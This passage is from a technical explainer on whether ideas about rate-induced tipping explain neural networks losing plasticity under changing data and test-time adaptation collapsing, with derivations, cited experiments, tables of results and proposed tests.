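$$\frac{(r-c)\,\lVert x^*\rVert}{(r-c)+\lVert x^*\rVert}$$

where $c$ is a distance between 0 and $r$. This is always less than $r-c$.

Finally, gradient descent must have *converged* to within about $c$ of the old minimum before the landscape changes. The parameters are then less than $c + (r-c) = r$ from the new minimum. They are still in the convex region, even with the slight shrinking of the ball that the exact proof allows for, so they converge to the new minimum. The same argument then applies to the next change.

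For example, if $r = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and the minimum is 10 units from the origin, the minimum can move about 0.83 units per stage. Over many stages it can move much further than the radius of the ball. But if a change narrows the valley, the guaranteed radius shrinks and the next change has to be smaller.

The second premise fits some changes better than others. If the inputs undergo an invertible linear transformation, the first layer can compensate exactly by transforming its weights, so the new loss is the old one in different coordinates, as the theorem assumes. Blending pixels fits this pattern most of the way. But when two pixels swap places, both have their average value in the halfway image, so the difference between them shrinks to zero there and then returns with the opposite sign. A network that uses this difference would need larger and larger weights as the halfway point approaches,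 and then weights of the opposite sign, so the minimum jumps far at that point however small the stages are.

Blended labels do not fit the theorem's premise because they raise the lowest possible loss, which a change of coordinates cannot do. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network can get arbitrarily close to zero loss when the label is a single class. If the label is half one class and half another, the lowest possible loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The theorem therefore does not cover label blending, the method that worked best on random image labels.

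The theorem assumes that gradient descent converges between changes, however long that takes, so its guarantee is the same whether the landscape changes every minute or every year. It bounds the size of a step given full retraining. In tipping terms, it rules out basin instability at each stage but does not supply a critical rate.

### Putting time back in

A simple calculation restores the missing speed. Suppose that the valley is a round bowl with curvature $\mu$ out to a distance $r$, and that parameters further out are lost. The minimum jumps a distance $J$ in the same direction at intervals of $T$. Between jumps, gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $e^{-\eta\mu T}$. Just after each jump, the gap therefore settles at $J/(1-e^{-\eta\mu T})$, and it stays within $r$ if the average speed $J/T$ is at most

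$$v_{\max} = \eta\mu r \cdot \frac{J/r}{-\ln(1-J/r)}$$

| Size of each jump, as a share of $r$ | Highest average speed, as a share of $\eta\mu r$ |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 |

For very small jumps, the limit is the critical speed of a steady slide, $\eta\mu r$, which is the learning rate times the steepest slope of the wall. Larger jumps need disproportionately long pauses. At an average speed of half $\eta\mu r$, the parameters keep up with jumps of $0.1r$ but not with jumps of $0.9r$. Adding time to the basin argument gives it the same mathematical form as rate-induced tipping. Liu and Mou did not take this step, and their experiments varied the size of the stages but did not separately vary how fast the network went through the same stages.

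### Did gradualness make the difference?

A network trained in 50 stages might do better simply because it trains for longer. For MNIST, Liu and Mou list 240 passes through the data per task for every method. If the 50 stages split those 240 passes, the comparison is fair, but each stage gets only about five passes, or 48 updates, which may be too few for the convergence that the theorem requires. If every stage gets 240 passes, convergence is more plausible, but the gradual network trains 50 times as long.

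An earlier experiment avoids this problem. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 and replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They replaced all the labels every 100,000 updates, or smaller shares more often, so that every network had the same number of updates and the same total relabelling. Replacing 1% at a time hardly affected learning, replacing 10% caused a much faster decline, and larger shares did more damage still.

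This is strong evidence that jump size matters when the average speed is the same. The bowl calculation predicts this pattern, but so would any explanation in which large jumps do lasting harm.

Making abrupt changes less often does not solve the problem. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 48 million handwritten digits and applied a new pixel permutation after every 10,000, 100,000 or one million examples. Accuracy declined from task to task at all three rates. On average, the task changed 100 times more slowly on the slowest schedule than on the fastest, but each jump was just as large.

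Blended labels could also help for a reason unrelated to small steps. If the path from the old labels to the new ones passes through uniform labels, which give every class the same probability for every image, the network does best at that point by ignoring the image. Training there would erase what the network had memorised and remove its overconfidence, much like a partial reset. However, task sampling protected plasticity on the language tasks without such a stage, since every example has either its old or its new label. The networks of Lyle and colleagues never trained on uniform labels either. A reset may therefore contribute to the success of blended labels, but it cannot explain all of the evidence.

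Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tested two more explanations. At the start of each task, they minimised a weighted average of the old and new losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{new}}$$

and raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 to 1. The old loss came from a single stored batch of examples. A small network learned 100 versions of CIFAR-10 in sequence, with 20,000 updates for each. In one series the pixels changed places, and in the other the class names did. Smoothing raised accuracy on both the training and the test data.

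Smoothing uses twice as much data per update, but doubling the batch size without smoothing gave only a slight gain. A second control switched tasks abruptly and raised the learning rate gradually after each switch. With permuted pixels, this worked about as well as smoothing. The landscape still jumped just as far, so the benefit there probably came from avoiding large, harmful first updates. With shuffled class names, raising the learning rate gradually had little effect, so smoothing must have helped in some other way.

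Slower transitions were also not always better. The best transition took 500 updates for permuted pixels and 5,000 for shuffled names, and one that lasted all 20,000 updates did considerably worse. Liu and Mou found that finer stages were always better, but using finer stages doesn't have to make the transition longer. When training time is limited, a longer transition leaves less time to train on the new task.

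In a larger test, Patil and colleagues adapted an image network trained on ImageNet to other styles of picture, such as sketches and paintings. After an abrupt switch, the network classified 75.9% of the new pictures correctly but only 14.0% of the ImageNet ones. Phasing out the ImageNet loss over the first 5% of training raised these figures to 76.1% and 50.3%. Keeping that loss at a constant weight for the same period and then removing it abruptly gave 76.1% and 51.5%. Keeping the ImageNet loss early in training therefore greatly improved retention, and removing it gradually made almost no further difference.

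### Accumulated damage or a lost basin

Rate-induced tipping can happen in a single change, whereas networks usually lose plasticity over many tasks. The main explanations for this loss involve damage that builds up in the network.

One kind of damage is the *dead unit*, a hidden unit that outputs zero for every input. No gradient flows through it, so its incoming weights stop changing. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels and saw the number of dead units jump immediately after a task change. When the labels change, a network that had made confident predictions is suddenly wrong on most examples, and the resulting large gradients can switch off a unit for all inputs at once. A more gradual change causes smaller errors. Consistent with this, Liu and Mou found fewer inactive units when they changed the task in finer stages.

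Dead units can accumulate from one task to the next. In Dohare and colleagues' permuted-digit experiments, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks at one learning rate. The weights had also grown, and the remaining units had become more redundant. A network in this state may fail on a task it would have learned easily as its first. Slowing down only the latest task change could prevent tipping, but it would not repair the network.

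Plasticity can also fade when the changes are small or when the environment does not change at all. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of photograph and added five more at a time until it had 100, still training on the old ones. The first addition doubled the number of classes, and the last raised it by about 5%. Yet the network fell behind networks trained from scratch only after 40 classes, and the gap widened as the relative changes became smaller. They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. The robot improved for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode. The robot's own behaviour still changed its training data, but no abrupt change of task could have caused the collapse.

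*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes such damage in terms of dynamical systems. It defines a trap as a set of parameters at which the gradient always points along the set, so gradient flow can never leave it. One trap consists of networks with permanently frozen units, and the other of networks with *cloned* units, which respond identically to every input and receive matching updates, so they remain identical.

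Unlike basins, these traps do not depend on the data. A change in the landscape may put parameters that were in the wrong basin into a good one, but cloned units stay cloned on every landscape, however slowly it moves. But Joudaki and colleagues found that, in a simple network with cloned units, a single update with noise equal to 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start an escape.

The plateau of the two-unit student is a small trap of this kind, and the student cannot leave it when the drift exceeds its critical value. Nobody has shown that fast drift also traps the larger networks that lose plasticity.

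Accumulated damage could also make tipping more likely. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), growing weights reduce a network's effective learning rate, and preventing too large a reduction mitigates the loss of plasticity. Since the critical speed is proportional to the learning rate, a network whose weights grow from task to task might tip at a drift speed it could once follow. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that before a network fails on a new task, the loss landscape where training starts has lost most of its meaningful directions of curvature. Lag is greatest in the flattest directions, so this would also make a moving minimum harder to track. These links are plausible but untested, so for now the loss of plasticity under abrupt change only resembles rate-induced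 tipping.

### Do large networks have separate basins?

The basin argument assumes that each minimum lies in its own separate valley, which may be wrong for large networks. Researchers can often find a low-loss path through parameter space between two trained networks, a property called *mode connectivity*. If the good solutions form one connected region, a network might move through that region as the task changes without reaching a basin boundary.

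*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) compared networks that learned tasks one after another with networks that learned them jointly, starting from the same solution to the first task. On rotated digits and CIFAR images, straight low-loss paths connected the joint solution to each of the sequential ones. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) reports that when networks train on stored examples of the old task while learning a new one, their solutions stay in the low-loss region around the first task's minimum.

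These findings count against the convexity premise, because the loss has no curvature along the floor of a flat valley. The standard tracking theorem for slow change also excludes such minima.

These results do not rule out basin boundaries in large networks. The straight paths depend on a shared starting point, and networks with different random starts can usually be joined only by a path with bends. All of the paths also connect networks already trained to a good solution, so the comparison would miss a poor minimum or a set of cloned units elsewhere in the landscape.

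The evidence is least relevant to random labels, where plasticity loss was most severe. One network can learn the rotated digits at all of the angles because the digits keep their identities. But if an image's random label changes between tasks, no network can get both labels right, so there is no joint solution to connect the two sequential ones.

One can also define a basin without isolated minima by treating a whole connected region of good solutions as the stable state. Its basin is then the set of all starting points from which training reaches the region. Movement within the region is harmless, and tipping means leaving its basin. A test for tipping would have to check whether training still brings the network to the region, since the network could be far from a given minimum without having tipped.

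### Landscapes moved slowly on purpose

Some training methods move the landscape slowly. A curriculum starts with easy examples and adds harder ones later, while a continuation method solves an easy version of a problem and follows the solution as the problem becomes harder. Patil and colleagues cite these methods as precedents for their smoothed losses. Both methods aim to track a good minimum to a place that training might not find directly. Ding and colleagues, in contrast, moved the landscape quickly to dislodge parameters from a poor minimum. If the good minimum persists along the whole path, a critical rate would set the fastest safe pace for a curriculum. Patil and colleagues also applied gradual change to a language model, OLMo-1B, phasing out its original training objective as they taught it to follow instructions. After an abrupt switch, versions that had trained for longer beforehand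 did worse. With smoothing, their performance held steady or improved. Mixing in a constant share of the original data also reduced the decline, so the benefit does not depend entirely on moving the objective slowly.

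## How to tell whether speed caused a failure, and whether it can be foreseen

Liu and Mou's experiments did not settle whether speed itself causes a loss of plasticity. The decisive test is to run the same path of change at several speeds, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the failure disappears below some speed.

In their simulations of rate-induced tipping, Nathaniel and colleagues shifted the sliding valley by 3 units at a rate of 1.25 and compared the result with the same ramp at half that rate. The exact formula for the sliding valley gives a critical rate of about 1.33 for this ramp without noise, so even the faster runs needed some noise to tip. When noise contributes to tipping, one run at each speed is weak evidence, and the test has to compare the share of runs that fail at each speed.

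### The same path at several speeds

In training, the test could start from one saved network that has settled in a good minimum. Copies of it then train on the same sequence of datasets, some with few updates per dataset and others with many. The test needs more than two speeds, because some systems tip only at intermediate speeds. The slowest copy should train to convergence on each dataset before moving to the next. If its solution changes without jumps, that is evidence that the minimum persists along the whole path.

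A slower run also gets more updates, which can improve a network for reasons unrelated to tipping. For example, if the minimum of a quadratic bowl with a curvature of 1 moves 10 units over 20 updates, a parameter trained with a learning rate of 0.1 ends 4.4 units behind. If the move takes 200 updates, the parameter ends only 0.5 units behind. Neither run has tipped, because the bowl has no boundary to cross. If the faster run gets another 180 updates on the final landscape, so that both have had 200, it ends almost at the minimum and closer to it than the slower run.

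The first control is therefore to keep training the fast run on the final dataset until it has had as many updates as the slow run. If the fast run catches up, it was only lagging. If it settles in a worse solution while the slow run keeps the good one, the total amount of training cannot explain the difference.

The slow run has still trained longer on the intermediate datasets. A second control removes this difference by changing the learning rate instead of the drift speed. Under gradient flow, only the ratio of drift speed to learning rate matters, so doubling the learning rate is equivalent to halving the speed, but it leaves the number of updates on each dataset unchanged. Also doubling the batch size keeps the effect of gradient noise about the same. This control works only if the steps are too small to overshoot, and momentum complicates it by adding another time scale.

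Frozen landscapes can also show when a fast run tipped. Researchers can copy the run at several points along the path and train each copy on the data from that point, held fixed. Copies made before the run tipped return to the tracked minimum, while later copies settle somewhere else.

### What the rival explanations predict

Other causes of failure respond differently to these experiments.

| Cause | Same path, slower | Fast run held on the final landscape | Further check |
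|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-induced tipping | failure disappears below some speed | stays in the wrong basin | the good minimum still exists, and the slow run is in it |
| Vanished minimum | failure remains | does not recover | even a run that converges at every stage loses the solution, always at the same point |
| Noise alone | failure becomes more likely, because the run lasts longer | recovers only by chance | larger batches help, and failures also happen on unchanging data |
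| Ordinary lag | gap shrinks smoothly, with no threshold | recovers | a higher learning rate shortens the gap |
| Accumulated damage | little help if the damage came from earlier changes | does not recover | a fresh network copes with the same change |
| Objective that degrades the model | failure remains or gets worse, because there are more updates | keeps getting worse | the model also fails on unchanging data, and stopping the updates prevents it |
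| Harder data | no effect | does not recover | a network trained on the latest data also does worse |

Some combinations make these differences harder to see. Noise alone makes slow runs fail more often, but noise combined with movement of the landscape makes fast runs fail more often. A network that tips reversibly eventually recovers, so it can look like one with a very long lag. If a minimum vanishes only briefly, it may reappear in a fast run before the network has moved far, whereas in a slow run the network moves too far away to return.

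A model's accuracy can fall because the new data are harder to classify, which is easy to overlook. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) divide an older model's accuracy on new data by the accuracy of a model trained on that data. If both models do equally badly, the ratio stays near 1, which suggests that the new data are harder. In yearbook photographs, they found that the features of the two classes overlapped more in later decades. Harder photographs may therefore partly explain the decline that Kumar and colleagues saw when they moved their Portraits target further into the future. The ratio cannot separate lag from tipping, since both lower it.

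### Models that adapt after deployment

A deployed model seldom receives correct labels. In *test-time adaptation*, it keeps updating on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. Tent, the method on which many others build, makes the model more confident by minimising the entropy of its predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class, right or wrong, and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. Tent adjusts only the scale and shift settings in the network's normalisation layers. As with pseudolabels, the model's errors can reinforce themselves.

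Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that most such methods eventually *collapse*, which they define as becoming less accurate than the same model without adaptation. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions at a time to ImageNet photographs, such as blur and snow. One fades while the other grows, in steps of 0.25 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. The combinations of severities are chosen to keep the unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant, at about 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium one and 2% in the hard one.

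The benchmark varies the speed by using 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each severity step. This comes close to the decisive test, but the runs don't all follow the same path. Each run has 7.5 million images, and therefore the same number of updates, so the fastest runs go through 7,500 severity steps and the slowest through only 1,500. A fair comparison would move the fastest run through only the first 1,500 steps and then hold it there.

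Press and colleagues averaged their results over the three speeds. In the medium version, the unadapted model classified 17.3% of the images correctly, compared with 1.4% for Tent and 1.1% for ETA, a version of Tent that updates only on selected images. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) gives the accuracy for each speed, in shorter runs of one million images.

| Method (medium version) | 1,000 images per step | 2,000 | 5,000 |
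|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.84% | 17.22% | 17.47% |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 updates | 37.41% | 42.71% | 44.71% |
| ETA, reset when entropy changes abruptly | 43.13% | 44.25% | 45.22% |

Accuracy was higher when the corruptions changed more slowly. The unadapted model, which cannot benefit from more time, also improved by 1.6 points, so the slower runs probably contained slightly easier images. The adapting model with regular resets improved by 7.3 points, most of which could be due to ordinary lag. Both adapting models returned to their original weights from time to time, so the comparison cannot show whether faster change makes a model without resets collapse.

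### How much of the collapse depends on speed

A model can get worse even if the data do not change. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on single, fixed corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then slowly fell.

A full collapse was reproduced in a model small enough to analyse, which had to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The model was trained on clean data. The data was then rotated slightly and given added noise, and the model minimised entropy on this fixed dataset for 60,000 steps. With moderate noise, it found the direction that separates the classes and stayed there. With stronger noise, mostly across that direction, it reached good accuracy early on, then moved to a solution with lower entropy and poor accuracy. Gradient descent worked as intended, but entropy was lowest at a solution with poor accuracy, and slower change cannot correct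 that.

Other triggers depend more on the kind of data than on how fast it changes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) links collapse to the severity of the shift. In a vision transformer, a measure of redundancy among the features rose by 3.1 between the two mildest levels of noise and by 97.9 between the two most severe. Models whose features were in poor condition at the start were more likely to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that adaptation also lowered accuracy on some very mild, fixed corruptions, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate and there was almost nothing to correct.

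Collapse is not inevitable. Press and colleagues ran Tent on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and it had not collapsed after 100 million images.

The degrading objective in the table therefore explains at least part of the collapse. Speed affects a model's accuracy between resets, but how much it contributes to the collapse is unknown, because none of these experiments ran a model without resets along the same path at several speeds. Collapse during test-time adaptation resembles rate-induced tipping, but has not yet been shown to be a case of it.

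### When to start again

Since adaptation helps at first and does harm later, Press and colleagues returned the model to its original weights every 1,000 updates. This method, RDumb, reached 38.9% accuracy on the medium version of CCC. It works because ETA gets close to its best accuracy within about 200 updates, so accuracy recovers quickly after each reset. In tests of different intervals, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

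*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that resetting at a fixed interval causes a sharp drop in accuracy each time, and that the interval must be chosen to suit the data. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset only when collapse seems near. Their method, ASR, averages the model's raw outputs over each batch and measures how concentrated they are on a few classes. If this concentration rises above its own running average, ASR resets at least half of the model's layers, starting with those nearest the output, and resets more if the rise is large. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier data back towards their earlier values.

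The table shows accuracy with each kind of reset. The ROID method continually blends some of the original weights back into the adapted ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
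| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

In these runs, ETA without resets scored 19.0% in the medium version, compared with 1.1% in the original study, so the size of the collapse varies considerably between implementations.

The best interval also varies. When Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's adaptive timing with a fixed schedule, average accuracy was 7.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates and 35.9% with one every 20,000, compared with 38.3% for the adaptive version. When they made each stage of the hard version last a random length of time, regular resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, whereas ASR raised it to 21.6%.

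For a reset to help after rate-induced tipping, the original weights must also lie in the current basin of the good minimum. CCC probably makes this more likely, because the corruptions come and go while the clean photographs underneath stay the same. If the good minimum had moved far away permanently, a reset could put the model back into the wrong basin.

### Recovery time and the time between shifts

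How much a reset or a shift harms performance depends on how long the model takes to recover. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a single shift after which the data stay the same, and defines *recovery complexity*, $\tau$, as the number of batches after which the probability that the model's excess loss is above a target $\epsilon$ stays at or below a chosen limit $\delta$. Excess loss is how far the model's loss is above that of the nearby parameters that minimise the unlabelled objective, which are the best that a learner without labels can aim for.

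Their lower bound applies to any method that sees only noisy gradients of the unlabelled objective, and their upper bound to plain gradient descent with one step per batch and a well-chosen learning rate:

$$\tau \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{C_\phi}{\alpha B m^2}\right), \qquad \tau \le O\!\left(\frac{C_\phi}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $m$ stands for $\sqrt{\zeta} + \sqrt{\zeta + 2\alpha\epsilon}$, and the $\Omega$ and $O$ hide constant factors. The other symbols are:

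- $B$, the batch size;
- $C_\phi$, which is 1 for independent batches and larger when successive inputs resemble each other;
- $\alpha$, how strongly the unlabelled gradient points in the direction that reduces the true loss;
- $\zeta$, the part of the mismatch between the two gradients that more data cannot remove;
- $\Delta_W$, the largest shift allowed, measured by the average distance $W_1$.

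If $\zeta$ is zero, the two bounds differ only by the logarithm. Halving $\alpha$ then quadruples the recovery time, while halving the target or the batch size doubles it. The size of the shift matters much less. With a target of 0.01, increasing the shift from 0.1 to 1 less than doubles the upper bound. If $\zeta$ is too large for the chosen target, the upper bound no longer applies, however long the model trains.

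Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each of three image benchmarks. When successive inputs were strongly correlated, the measured alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed. Its updates were then increasing the true loss, so more time between shifts would not have helped.

Zhou and colleagues extend the result to a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ shifts. The share of the time that the model spends above its target is at most

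$$\delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

The second term is the recovery time divided by the average time between shifts, $T/(K+1)$. If recovery takes 100 batches and a shift comes every 1,000, the second term is 10%. If a shift comes every 100 batches, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The analysis approximates gradual change by a series of jumps, with at most about $2V/\Delta_W$ jumps for a path of length $V$. If the data move at an average speed $v = V/T$, the second term becomes roughly $2v\tau/\Delta_W$, which is proportional to the speed. The guarantee therefore holds only below a certain speed, but this is not a critical rate, because the theorem does not show that faster change causes failure. The theorem also assumes that the unlabelled objective has a single valley and that the parameters stay within it, which rules out tipping.

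The same comparison may explain the effect of speed on CCC. In the medium version, a passage from one corruption to the next takes about 34 severity steps. ETA needs 12,500 images to adapt from scratch, which is 37% of a passage at the fastest speed and 7% at the slowest. A model that resets regularly therefore spends a larger share of each passage readapting when the corruptions change quickly.

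### Why the usual warning sign fails

Climate scientists and ecologists often look for *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In a valley with curvature $k$ at its floor, gradient descent multiplies a small gap by $a = 1-\eta k$ at each update. If noise adds a variance of $s^2$ each time, the correlation between successive gaps is $a$, and their variance is

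$$\frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

As the valley flattens, $a$ approaches 1 and both quantities rise. The variance is $1.3\,s^2$ at $a = 0.5$, $5.3\,s^2$ at 0.9 and $50\,s^2$ at 0.99.

Slower recovery is a suitable warning sign for a vanishing minimum because the valley floor has to flatten before it merges with the hilltop. A valley that only slides keeps its shape, but recovery can still slow because a lagging parameter sits further up the wall, where the curvature is lower. In the sliding valley at three quarters of the critical speed, the curvature at the tracked position is half its value at the floor. But a run that barely keeps up climbs nearly as far as one that tips, so you can't tell from slower recovery which run will cross the hilltop.

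Huang and colleagues ran 300,000 simulations of the sliding valley, all with the same ramp but different noise. About 37% tipped. The variance rose both in the runs that tipped and in those that did not, and the correlation between successive values did not distinguish the two groups. The results were similar in the peat model and in a system with a moving cycle.

### Three attempts at prediction

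The same researchers trained neural networks to distinguish tipping runs from safe ones using each run's earlier values, with a separate network for each warning time. For the sliding valley, the success rate rose from 60% at 100 time steps before tipping to 95% at 10 steps before. Half of the test runs tipped, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a run left the range of nearly all the safe runs, caught fewer than 20% of the tipping runs over the same period. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks detect the lag, which is how far the system is from its stable state. The networks trained on tens of thousands of runs from each system, and that much data is rarely available outside a simulation.

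Nathaniel and colleagues' method needs no labelled examples of tipping. It describes the system by a set of features, including the outside condition that drives the change, and fits a linear rule that predicts their next values. This approach comes from Koopman theory, which represents complicated motion by linear rules for suitable features. The warning sign is the prediction error, which increases if the stable state drifts in a way the rule does not capture.

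In their simulations of rate-induced tipping, this error separated tipping from non-tipping runs better than variance or correlation did. They also applied it to ten runs of a NASA climate model. Two of those runs ended with a much weaker Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. The error rose earlier and more strongly in those two, with a marked increase around the simulated year 2150.

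No fixed error level indicates danger, so interpreting the error requires comparable runs that did not tip. The error can also fail to reveal tipping, because it stays at zero if the features describe the motion perfectly, even while the system loses its stable state.

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* aims for a method that works on new systems without retraining. Its network, TipPFN, learned from about a million synthetic tasks, all with bifurcation-induced tipping. It takes a short series of measurements, along with up to three other runs of the same system for comparison, and estimates the system's distance from a bifurcation on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the bifurcation).

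Across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, TipPFN detected transitions earlier and more accurately than the older methods, including the networks of Huang and colleagues. The tests included rate-induced tipping, which was absent from TipPFN's training data. Those cases have no bifurcation to approach, so the estimate cannot be a distance to one. It may still work as a warning if both kinds of tipping look similar in the data.

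None of the three groups tried its method on the training of a neural network. Training would in some ways be an easier setting than the climate, because researchers can repeat a training run at half speed, which they cannot do with the Atlantic. These repeats would supply the comparison runs that the Koopman method needs. Researchers can also copy a network partway through a change and train the copy with the current data held fixed. If the copy returns to the tracked solution, the network is still in the right basin, but it may already lag too far behind to stay there if the change continues. Checking that would require training a copy ahead of the original on data that changes at the expected speed, and that data may not exist yet.
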